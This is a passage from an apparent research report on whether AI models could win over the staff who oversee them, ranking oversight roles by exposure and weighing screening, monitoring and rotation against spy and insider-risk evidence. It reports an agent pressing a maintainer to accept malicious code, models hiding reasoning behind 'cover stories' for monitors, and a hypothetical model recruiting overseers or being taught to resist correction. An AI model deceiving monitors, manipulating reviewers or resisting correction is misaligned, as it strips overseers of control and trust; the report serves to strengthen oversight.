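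The experiments also show what models can do when told to persuade, which is different from what they do unasked. The agent in AISI's July 2026 exercise pressed a human gatekeeper, the software maintainer, to accept malicious code, but did not succeed. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report as saying that no real-world harm is known to have resulted.

### Why persuasion isn't conversion

An AI that persuades someone changes one opinion, by some amount, for some time. Conversion also involves identity and loyalty, so a larger effect on the same 100-point scale still wouldn't be conversion. People can agree with a movement and still leave it, as the married student in the 1965 study did, or join before they agree, as Lester did.

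Movements also seem to use different methods from the AI models. In the political experiments, models persuaded people mainly by supplying information, and appeals to people's values were less effective. Converts usually had friends in the movement before they joined, then spent their days among people who shared the belief. Nine minutes of well-argued text provides neither, and an opinion formed that way remains open to a better argument from someone else, whereas a loyal person is more likely to explain that argument away.

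Persuasion could still be a step towards conversion. An overseer who becomes convinced that a model's restrictions are unjust has a reason to sympathise with it, and might look for colleagues who feel the same. None of these experiments followed people long enough or closely enough to see whether this happens.

An AI system could get one bad decision approved without converting the reviewer. It might only have to convince them that one warning sign is a false alarm, and the damage could be as great as if they were loyal to it. But the system would have to persuade that reviewer again at the next decision, perhaps in front of a colleague who disagreed, while a convert would look for ways to help it without being asked.

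## Which oversight roles are most exposed

Nobody has measured how often people in different oversight jobs become attached to the systems they check. The best available guide is to compare the cases so far, each of which only partly resembles an overseer's work.

### The cases side by side

The table uses the four conditions from the research on converts that seem most relevant to overseers. The last column gives the furthest of the five steps that people in each case seem to have reached (liking, attachment, changed belief, loyalty, or action in the job).

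| Case | Earlier strain | Turning point | Bond | Intensive contact | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Church converts | Reported, perhaps with hindsight | Yes | Strong | Daily, among believers | Loyalty, and action for the movement |
| Connolly, FBI handler | Little sign | Doubtful | Strong, from childhood | Occasional, over 15 years | Action in the job |
| Lemoine, Google tester | Little sign | Doubtful | Strong | Months of chats, few fellow believers | Changed belief, some loyalty |
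| Four-week trial | Not tested | Not tested | Weak on average | 20 short chats | Attachment in some, small change in belief |
| GPT-4o campaigners and persona users | Some evidence | Withdrawal of the model, after attachment | Strong in many posts | Frequent, with fellow users | Attachment, near loyalty in some |
| Persuasion experiments | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Usually one chat | Changed belief, small public actions |

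Everyone in the table who did much more than change their opinion had a strong bond. There is much less evidence that they were under strain before the first contact. But most of these people were noticed because they did something unusual. Overseers who grew fond of a system and kept doing their jobs properly would have left no record, so the table can't show how often a bond leads to action.

Connolly is the only person in the table who clearly used his job to protect someone he supervised. He also had more power to do so than the others, and his career benefited from it. Lemoine had access to LaMDA but no say over its release, and GPT-4o's users had neither. In no known case did someone with a strong tie to an AI system also have real authority over it. The people in the AI cases may not have gone as far as Connolly because ties to AI are weaker, or because they had so little power to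 act.

### What makes a job more exposed

Hours of contact with the AI are the most obvious feature of an exposed role, since beliefs about AI consciousness shifted in the four-week trial only among people with repeated contact. But liking for the warm models faded, so more contact doesn't always increase affection.

The topic of conversation also matters. In the same trial, personal topics raised reliance more than a warm manner did. A tester who spends an hour discussing grief or loneliness with a model is probably more exposed than one who spends a day discussing database errors with it.

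Working with the same model or persona for a long time should also raise the risk. Connolly handled the same man for fifteen years, and some of GPT-4o's users mourned a particular character. The evidence here is weaker, because the mourners were already attached and giving the model a memory made little difference in the trial.

Working alone removes the colleagues who might disagree. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering on Claude Code, said her team's work could become lonely because everyone was spending so much time with agents (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). Anthropic introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches, and Fung thought both had worked. At Meta, members of a 6,500-person team improving the company's AI models complained of menial tasks and little contact with other employees.

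Ties to colleagues can weaken even in a full office. Anthropic found that its engineers now ask Claude first about things they used to ask one another. One of them said it was sad to "need" people less. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends that engineers who want to understand a piece of code ask Claude, not the author. This is efficient, but an engineer who doubts Claude's work may end up raising that doubt with Claude instead of a colleague.

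A job can also come with a moral cause. The Unification Church's converts thought they were helping to save the world, Connolly and Bulger shared the cause of fighting the Mafia, and a colleague introduced Lemoine as "Google's conscience". An overseer whose job is to look after a model, or to make it good, has such a cause from the start. The evidence for this feature comes only from the case histories, and no experiment has tested it.

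An overseer's power to act for the system mainly affects how much damage they could do if they became attached to it. It makes attachment more likely only if the system is planning to recruit someone, because it would then have reason to focus on people who can approve, release or copy it. A model that is merely agreeable will be just as agreeable to people without that power.

### Nine roles compared

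The ranking below orders the roles by likelihood of attachment, as inferred from these features. There is little research on the people who do these jobs, and most of it covers raters and adversarial testers. The ranking of the other roles is based on what the jobs seem to require.

| Role | Likelihood of attachment | Damage if it happens | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who shape a model's character | High | High | Long contact with one persona, and a moral purpose |
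| Model-welfare researchers | High | Medium | Concern for the model is the job, but they mostly advise |
| Adversarial testers | Medium to high | Medium | Long, often emotional conversations |
| Managers of AI agents | Medium | Medium or high | Daily contact, mostly practical |
| Government evaluators | Medium | High | Close contact, but with several companies' models |
| Log reviewers | Low to medium | Medium to high | They read and seldom converse |
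| Answer raters | Low to medium | Low for one rater | Short exchanges, little continuity |
| Security staff with privileged access | Low | Very high | Little personal contact, great power |
| Executives who decide on release | Low | Very high | They see reports more than conversations |

Someone who shapes a model's character decides how it should talk and what it should value, then reads its replies to check for the intended personality. It would be natural to grow fond of the result, and that might even help them do the job well. But their attachment could do a lot of damage, because training can spread their choices to every user. For example, they might teach the model to resist correction, believing that this respects its character.

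Model-welfare researchers are supposed to care about the model's interests, so the only warning sign would be concealment, such as urging colleagues not to record a fault because the company might retrain the model.

Log reviewers seem safer because they don't need to answer the model or be polite to it, but the model may still be writing with them in mind. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to people familiar with the work, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or present a misleading "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. This is deception rather than recruitment, but a reviewer who reads months of considerate-sounding reasoning could come to trust the model.

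Raters usually see many short answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build language models, describes how Anthropic found some of its early raters on the crowd-work sites MTurk and Upwork, and later used outside firms to hire and manage such workers. Their tasks include choosing between answers and trying to provoke unsafe ones. Contract workers may have weak ties to the company whose model they rate, but each has little influence. The greater danger is that they share a taste for warmth, which training can reward.

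Some rating work is more personal. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked raters to name relevant parts of their identity and revisit memories while judging answers. Some raters engaged deeply, others withdrew, and some revised their judgements. They were confiding in a research task, not befriending a model, but the two could become more alike if a similar task took place in conversation with a chatbot.

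How much strain ordinary rating causes is unknown. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites well-documented strain in content moderation and safety labelling, where people see disturbing material at high speed with little support, but describes direct evidence about people who rank answers as limited. Strain caused by the job also differs from the tension in the Lofland-Stark model, which people felt before they met the movement.

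The people most likely to act improperly for a model may not be the ones who could do the most harm. Suppose one character designer in 100 would act improperly, but only one security engineer in 10,000. If the engineer could do a thousand times as much harm, for example by copying the model's weights to an outside server, the expected harm from the engineer's role would be ten times as great. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an employer shouldn't look only at the people who seem fondest of the model.

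The roles also overlap. A security engineer who directs a team of AI agents is also a manager of agents and has far more contact with them than the ranking reflects.

### An adversarial tester and an executive

Adversarial testers, or red-teamers, work in the conditions most like those in which Lemoine grew attached to LaMDA. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) says that more than 100 outside testers worked on that model between March and June 2024. Ten began with single exchanges on an early version, and by the last phase 65 were holding spoken conversations with near-final versions on their phones, much as a customer would.

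During early testing, OpenAI noticed that some testers and internal users talked as if they had formed a connection with the model, using language such as "This is our last day together." This is some of the most direct evidence that people can begin to bond with a model while testing it, but it is ambiguous. OpenAI had asked testers to explore risks from emotional perception and from treating the model as human, so some may have been acting. OpenAI said the cases appeared harmless and did not report how many there were.

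Testing an AI system by playing a part is demanding in itself. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interactional labor" for the work of posing as a malicious person, drawing out a harmful reply, recording it and starting again. The paper cites testers who reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

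Pendse and colleagues compare this with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she answered wrongly. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text. A tester who threatens or insults a model all day might feel something similar and want to make it up to the model. This is speculation, since the guilt testers report may be about the harmful material and not the model.

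The strain might just as easily turn testers against a model. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people tried to make models produce prejudice about groups they themselves belonged to. They became more distressed and thought less of their own group. Some laughed at the model's bluntness at first but stopped finding it funny as the replies became more realistic. Probably few of them would want to protect the model. Not all testing is this unpleasant, and testers in one Anthropic study felt positive about the work.

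*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, but warns that long exposure may change testers' personal beliefs. *Locating Risk* (2025) also lists changes in belief among the documented risks to people who label, moderate or test harmful material. Such changes don't necessarily favour the model, and they may depend more on the material than on what produced it.

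Secrecy may make testers more vulnerable than strain does. Companies encourage or require testers to keep their discoveries confidential, and many testers are not formal employees. If testers aren't allowed to talk about their work, a partner or friend can't object to their growing attachment to the AI, and a contractor may have no close colleague to notice it.

If a tester becomes attached and leaves a fault out of a report, the damage depends largely on whether someone else is likely to find it. With 65 people testing one model, another tester often would. But OpenAI's testers spoke 45 languages, so only one or two people may have been able to notice a problem in some of them. A tester with rare expertise can therefore have a great deal of power, even in an otherwise minor role.

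Executives who decide on releases have less opportunity to become attached to a model, because they mostly learn about it from staff, test results and sales forecasts, and may seldom talk to it about anything personal. But a single approval can put a faulty model in front of hundreds of millions of people.

Formal rules can limit how much the executive's feelings matter. OpenAI allowed the release of GPT-4o only if the model scored "medium" or lower in each of four risk categories after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. The model scored low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. Even with a fixed limit, people still have to decide how to score a borderline case, which leaves some room for favouritism.

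The model could also reach an executive through a trusted employee who admires it or by serving as the executive's adviser. But an executive hardly needs to be recruited to want a release, as OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update in April 2025 showed, so loyalty to the model would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial optimism.

### Managers and their AI "employees"

Managers of AI agents are the only group for which an experiment has tested how a job's arrangement affects oversight. According to a magazine summary, managers check AI systems less when they think of them as employees, but the original study's conclusion is more qualified.

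For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 23% worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on a chart of staff or workflows. In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents, which were the same for everyone. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to write the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

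Across the 813 managers in the analysis, describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to any of the main results. But among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart, accuracy scores were 16% lower when they thought an AI employee had written the documents than when they thought they had used an AI tool (about 37 out of 100, compared with 44). The score combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their objections that were correct.

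The same managers more often asked for someone else to review the documents, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money. Half of the managers in the tool group asked for a review, and describing the AI as an employee raised that share by 22 percentage points. Managers given the employee description also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

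This is decent evidence that the label matters in some workplaces, but the subgroup was small. If 23% of the analysed managers belonged to it, it had fewer than 190 people, or about 60 for each description. A difference that appears in one subgroup and not overall is also more likely to be a fluke. Wiles and colleagues checked whether the managers' AI use, industry or company size could explain the pattern, and none reproduced it.

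The managers don't seem to have been fond of ALEX-3. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles describing their attitude as "it's already not my job." Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, mentions a company where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin, the company's agent, made a mistake. Blaming the agent is nearly the opposite of loyalty, because a recruited manager would be more likely to make excuses for it.

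Indifference can harm oversight as much as affection for the AI can. Asking for a second review makes sense if the reviewer reads the work carefully, but that person might assume that checking is someone else's job.

### Staff who grew more alarmed

In autumn 2026, many staff at AI companies opposed releasing their models, which suggests that close contact with powerful models doesn't usually produce sympathy for them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

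Some staff had already left. IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reports warnings from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that autumn and was proposing AI rules for New York City.

This is the best evidence against the idea that working near a model makes people take its side. These employees had presumably seen far more of the models' abilities than the public had, and what they saw frightened them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and people who expect to be tricked have a reason to check again.

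This evidence is limited because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented people do, and because nobody knows how many hours Mills's sources spent talking with a model. Fear of a system also doesn't rule out loyalty to it, just as knowing that Bulger was a murderer didn't stop Connolly from being loyal to him.

Several employees were also alarmed about their employers, fearing that executives would put profit before safety or thinking that executives had lost touch with the risks. The companies dispute this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. An overseer who has lost faith in the company might watch the model more closely, or might be more receptive to a model whose output expresses the same complaint.

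Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) repeats a claim that some Anthropic engineers worship Claude. A Spectator columnist attributed the claim to Silicon Valley gossip, and the article calls it unverified, so it shouldn't count as evidence. The article also cites a BBC report in which some AI company employees said they worked up to 90 hours a week, which would leave little time for friends who might notice a change in them.

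The resignations may also affect oversight by changing who is left to do it. Each time an alarmed employee leaves, the company loses someone who was unlikely to take a model's side, and the people who stay may on average be more comfortable with the model. A team could therefore become more sympathetic to its model without any member changing their mind.

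## What the screening of intelligence staff shows about screening overseers

If some oversight jobs expose people to more risk than others, an employer could try to fill the riskier jobs with people who are hard to win over. Intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories have long had a similar problem, because one disloyal employee among thousands can do enormous damage. They have tried background checks, interviews, lie detectors and constant observation, and researchers have studied how well some of these methods work.

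### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses the recording to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used the test to screen staff at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for such screening. It used a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, to illustrate the main difficulty.

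The base rate, the share of a population with the trait a test looks for, is therefore one in 1,000. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if examiners tested a random spy and a random loyal employee, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten. According to the review, a real polygraph would do worse.

Examiners must also decide how suspicious a result has to look before it counts as a failure. The table shows what happens if they set that threshold low, to catch most of the spies, or high, to spare most of the loyal staff.

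| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

With the low bar, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The high bar raises that share to about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass.

This happens because there are so few spies. At the low bar, the test wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 1,600 people, and catches 80% of the ten spies, or eight. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies the test catches and *f* the share of loyal employees it wrongly fails, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, that chance is about 0.005, or half of one per cent.

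The same arithmetic makes claims about accuracy misleading. With the high bar, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without testing them would classify 99.9% correctly.

The review estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where an examiner can ask a clear question, such as whether someone took a file home yesterday. In real screening, the examiner doesn't know what the person might have done, so the questions have to be vague, and two people who committed the same small infraction may react to them quite differently. Innocent people may also react like liars because they are anxious or expect the examiner to disbelieve them.

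Screening job applicants is harder still, because it means predicting what they will do. The National Research Council found no explicit, plausible theory that would connect, say, past drug use with later disclosure of secrets. An employer screening overseers before they meet the AI system would also need such a theory. The Lofland-Stark model is a weak candidate, because its claims about people's lives before they meet a movement are its least supported.

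A lie detector would also be poorly suited to finding converts, because it is meant to catch people who know they are lying, and a recruited overseer may sincerely believe that they are serving the purpose of the job. They would have something to hide only after doing the system a favour, such as leaving a fault out of a report, and perhaps not even then if they had persuaded themselves that the fault was unimportant.

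The review accepted that polygraphs may deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions. These effects depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and the review found no evidence that a real one draws out more confessions than a dummy. It considered it a greater danger that security officials would believe in the test themselves and relax their other precautions. Congress had already directed the Department of Energy in December 2001 to write new polygraph rules once it had the review's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending polygraph screening among the options.

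### Why Americans have spied

Knowing more about why people spy might improve screening. The main American research on this comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been betraying its secrets for 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed published information on 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences.

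Money was a motive for 28% of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second, at 22%. Resentment of an employer and the wish to please someone were nearly tied for third. Sixty-eight per cent received no payment.

These figures give only limited support to the idea that spying has moved away from bribery and towards something more like recruitment. A quarter of the recent offenders were caught before they could pass anything on, which may be why some earned nothing. The group also includes people who leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws, and many leakers presumably never expected a foreign government to pay them. The numbers are also small, since 22% of 67 people is only about 15.

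An earlier study from the same centre found that divided loyalties had been the sole motive in 20% of cases before 1990 and in 57% afterwards, according to the magazine Washingtonian. The 57% can't be compared directly with the later study's 22%, because the two studies counted motives differently and covered different sets of cases. Both suggest that loyalty to another country or cause is an important motive, but they don't give a firm estimate of how important it is.

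How people started spying is more relevant to whether AI systems could recruit their overseers. Sixty per cent of the recent offenders volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. This fits Lofland's later view that converts largely convert themselves. Of the rest, a foreign intelligence service recruited 60%, and family or friends recruited the other 40%. Forty per cent is surprisingly high, and although it is only about 11 people, it fits what Snow and Phillips found among the Buddhist converts.

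Herbig also discusses personal crises and other triggers as a possible link between espionage and other kinds of betrayal at work. The study can't show whether a crisis, such as a divorce or a failed career, makes someone more likely to spy, because everyone in it had committed an offence. The turning points in the Buddhist testimonies also lack a comparison group. The study also leaves out spies who were never discovered, who may have had calmer lives or hidden their troubles better.

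### The critical path

Researchers on insider risk, the danger that employees will harm their own organisation, have combined factors like these into a model called the critical path. Shaw and Sellers set it out in 2015 in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. According to Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, the model begins with predispositions that people bring to the organisation, such as psychiatric problems, past rule violations or risky contacts. Stressors then raise the risk, and the person starts to behave in ways that colleagues could notice. The organisation often responds badly, by ignoring the behaviour or making the person angrier.

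Suppose an engineer with a history of breaking security rules loses a promotion. He starts arguing with colleagues and copying files he doesn't need. His manager avoids him, and human resources sends him a formal warning without asking what is wrong. A few months later he sells the files. According to the model, the organisation could have changed the outcome at several points, for instance by helping him after the lost promotion or asking about the files.

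The critical path clearly resembles the Lofland-Stark model of conversion, with predispositions corresponding roughly to tension and stressors to turning points. Both models describe conditions that accumulate, and both allow some variation in the order. Both also rely heavily on what investigators learned about people after they had converted or betrayed their organizations. Analysts like the critical path partly because it reads as a story that makes sense to people with experience in the field. That is some reason for caution, since McKinnon objected to the conversion model because its conditions follow the structure of a good story.

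The differences matter more for overseers. The critical path includes social contacts among its risks, but it has no close equivalent of intensive interaction, which was the best-supported condition in studies of converts. It is also designed mainly to detect people in decline. A paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry and government group, describes the change from loyal professional to malicious insider as a deterioration that is usually gradual, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. A convert may seem to be getting better. Some of the Nichiren Shoshu members got on better with the people around them after joining. An overseer who had grown devoted to a model might be cheerful, punctual and happy to take extra shifts, so a manager trained to look for resentful employees would have no reason to be concerned.

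On the other hand, the critical path includes the employer's conduct, which the conversion model leaves out. Connolly's managers dismissed an allegation against him without properly looking into it, and Lemoine says a Google vice president laughed at his concerns. Whether or not these responses changed what either man did, an employer can improve its own conduct more easily than it can predict which of its staff will become loyal to a model.

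### Continuous evaluation of people who handle nuclear weapons

One alternative to a single test is to keep monitoring staff. The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program applies to people who guard, maintain or control nuclear weapons. Officials first check each person's background, medical records and past conduct. Supervisors, colleagues and medical staff must then report anything that might make the person less reliable, such as heavy drinking, a family crisis or a new medicine that causes drowsiness. People must also report their own problems. A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties for a few weeks and then let them return, or remove them from the programme.

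This design improves on a polygraph because it can respond to changes in a person's life after hiring and allows a mild response when the evidence is weak. It also removes many people. By the Defense Department's count, the armed forces disqualified about 5,000 of the roughly 120,000 people in the programme each year in the mid-1970s, or about 4%, often for drug or alcohol abuse.

It is hard to say what these removals achieved. No American in the programme has set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but such an event was always extremely unlikely, and the weapons are also protected by locks, codes and a rule that two people must be present. Researchers can't tell how much the personnel checks contributed. No one knows how many of the 5,000 would have done anything dangerous.

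The programme also depends on colleagues being willing to speak up. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The scandal involved about 90 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drug use. Cheating on a test is much less serious than disloyalty, and the officers probably thought they were helping one another. But it went on among people who had a formal duty to report each other's lapses. A team of overseers who all liked a model might be just as slow to report a colleague for going easy on it.

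### Why a personality test would catch few recruits

Many employers use integrity tests, questionnaires meant to predict misconduct at work. Some ask directly about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, while others measure traits such as conscientiousness. In a 2012 meta-analysis, which pooled many earlier studies, Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated the correlation between test scores and misconduct at 0.32, after correcting for errors in measuring misconduct. An older meta-analysis by Ones and colleagues had reported a stronger correlation.

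A correlation of 0.32 means the scores account for about a tenth of the variation in misconduct. That can be useful to a company that hires thousands of shop assistants and wants to lose less stock, but it isn't enough to pick out one future traitor. The studies also measured things like theft and absence, which are common and which most people know to be wrong. A recruited overseer might be unusually honest and conscientious in every other respect. Lemoine, for example, might well have scored highly on an integrity test.

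Suppose a company employs 500 overseers, one of whom a model will eventually recruit, and screens them with a personality test as good as the imaginary polygraph. With the low bar, the test would flag about 80 people who would never have done anything wrong, and it would have a one in five chance of missing the future recruit. With the high bar, it would flag only about two innocent people, but it would have a four in five chance of missing the recruit.

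A real test would almost certainly do worse, because it would have to look for traits like long-standing frustration or a search for meaning, which are common among people who never convert to anything. Heirich found that his comparison group of Catholics was about as stressed as the converts, and the workshop guests who went home after a weekend had been interested enough in religious teaching to sign up for it. An employer who rejected everyone with such traits would lose many good testers, including some whose seriousness about right and wrong makes them good at the job.

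The calculation depends on recruitment being rare, and nobody knows the true rate. Attachment to a model may be much more common. If 50 of the 500 overseers were attached, the same test with its low threshold would correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 72 others. More than a third of the flags would be correct, which is enough to justify a conversation with a manager but not a dismissal. Asking overseers from time to time how they feel about the system they work with therefore makes more sense than guessing at the hiring stage who will become attached to it. Nobody has yet validated a questionnaire for this purpose, and overseers could easily give false answers if they thought their jobs were at risk.

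The polygraph review also explains that an imperfect screening test can be useful when there is a better test for the people it flags. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with unreliable tests, but they usually have such a follow-up, and the review pointed out that the polygraph has none. Companies that oversee AI are in a better position because they can check the overseer's work. A second tester can repeat part of the first one's testing, or a manager can plant a known fault in the system and see whether the overseer reports it. These checks address a specific question about conduct instead of a vague one about loyalty, and the polygraph evidence suggests that specific questions are much easier to answer.

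### What AI companies do now

AI companies have recently done more to guard against disloyal staff, but they mainly worry about human spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for roles watching "internal risk". Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access to sensitive material and monitors insider risk. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned of job applicants with false identities and of states putting pressure on employees after they join.

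Anthropic and OpenAI are recruiting many more people to deal with insider threats. According to recruitment firm data in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Anthropic had 33 related hires or openings in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI had 22, up from nine. One of Anthropic's investigator jobs involves reviewing security logs and conducting sensitive interviews with staff. The tools for such work include software that raises an alert when someone's behaviour on the company's systems suddenly changes.

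The companies have reason to worry about their own staff. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a new AI company. He has not been convicted.

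DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls would also be useful against a recruited overseer. They work the same way whether the employee is acting for money, a foreign government or a model, so the company doesn't have to guess which. Monitoring is less likely to help, because software that looks for unusual downloads would detect someone copying a model's weights but not a tester who wrote a slightly more favorable report than the evidence justified.

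Insider-risk programs can also catch dissenters. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after its security team opened their personal phones during a leak investigation and found disappearing messages to an outside researcher. The three denied leaking anything and said the dismissals damaged a culture of openness the company had once valued. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employer that treats contact with critics as a warning sign may lose the people most likely to notice that a colleague has become too lenient with a model.

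Security checks also tend not to cover a company's senior executives. A recruiter of security staff told the same outlet that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. That would be a serious gap in oversight, since an executive can approve a release.

Anthropic also asks applicants about their values. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews to see how candidates actually think* adds that the interview covers ethical dilemmas and that candidates are expected to think critically about Anthropic itself. According to The Information, a recruiter told one engineer that few applicants get through this stage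 unscathed.

These accounts describe interviews about values, not psychological tests for vulnerability to a model. The question about the stock price seems a good test of whether someone would put safety before money, although anybody who has read about the company can guess the right answer. It reveals little about whether they would put safety before the interests of a model they had come to care about. Interviews like this might even favour people looking for a moral cause, who could be more open to believing that a model needs their help. That is a guess, since nobody has published figures on how people who passed the interview later behaved.

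### Loneliness, faith and illness

Even if a test for vulnerability worked, employers often could not legally use it. American law bars most private companies from giving employees or applicants a lie detector test, with limited exceptions. The security chief quoted by Huxiu recommends polygraphs where necessary for companies involved in national security, but many of those companies could not lawfully give the tests themselves. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations before a job offer, and these can include psychological tests designed to reveal a mental disorder. Once someone is in the job, the employer needs a work-related reason to require one. Federal law also prohibits most employers from rejecting people because of their religion. In the European Union, data protection law specially restricts the use of information about health and belief.

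Loneliness has no such protection of its own, but questions about it can easily reveal depression, a recent bereavement or a disability that keeps someone at home. They would also count against people who have just moved to a new country for the job and may have plenty of friends a year later.

The evidence would not justify these exclusions in any case. Few of the Nichiren Shoshu converts had been religious seekers, so a test for that trait would have missed most of them. The 2008 study found that espionage offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens with ties abroad. Yet 65% of American spies were still native born, according to Secrecy News' *The Changing Face* (2008). A rule against hiring naturalised citizens would likewise have missed most of the spies, and it would have shut out a very large number of loyal people.

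Such screening could also make oversight worse. If overseers know they may lose their jobs for admitting to loneliness or depression, they will hide it from the people who could help. Some may confide in the model instead and come to rely on it more, as people did in the four-week trial, which is close to what the employer was trying to prevent.

### Help at a turning point

A gentler approach would be to help overseers when their lives change. An employer could offer a month or two of work with less personal contact with the model to anyone who has recently lost a relative, separated from a partner or moved to a new city. A red-teamer, for example, might review test results or check other people's reports. The employer could also offer counselling, shorter shifts or regular meetings with a colleague.

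The case for this holds even if no one can predict who will convert. Turning points are common, and most people who accepted the offer would never have been at risk. But a false alarm would do them very little harm, whereas an innocent employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career. A cheap and kind measure can be worth taking on weak evidence, and helping bereaved staff is worthwhile even if it has no effect on their loyalty.

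A compulsory transfer might take someone away from the colleagues who keep them steady, just when they have lost other ties, so changing the person's tasks would be better than changing their team. Staff might also see the offer as a mark against them. The nuclear programme has tried to avoid this by treating a short suspension as routine rather than a punishment, but people who suspect that a suspension will harm their careers have a reason to keep quiet. Someone who is already attached to the model may resent losing contact with it, as many of GPT-4o's users did when OpenAI withdrew it.

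No trial has tested whether support or temporary reassignment prevents overseers from becoming attached to an AI system, and the evidence that turning points matter for conversion is only moderate. The approach also depends on the employer learning about the change in a person's life. It would not have helped with Connolly, who was in no obvious crisis.

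## Rotation of loan officers, auditors and officials

Support at a turning point only reaches overseers whose troubles the employer knows about, but regular rotation between posts doesn't require knowing who is at risk. Banks, audit firms and governments use rotation to stop staff from getting too close to the people they check.

Rotation could work by ending a relationship before it affects someone's judgement. It could also bring in a successor who notices what the previous person had stopped seeing, or make the current person more careful because they know a successor is coming. The distinction between these effects matters for AI oversight because a new overseer would still be dealing with the same model.

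### Loan officers who expected a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies a multinational bank in Argentina that recommended moving each business borrower to a new loan officer after three years. The working paper, which became a 2010 article in the Journal of Finance, covers 1,248 firms and 100 officers. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5, so officers were partly assessing their own lending recommendations.

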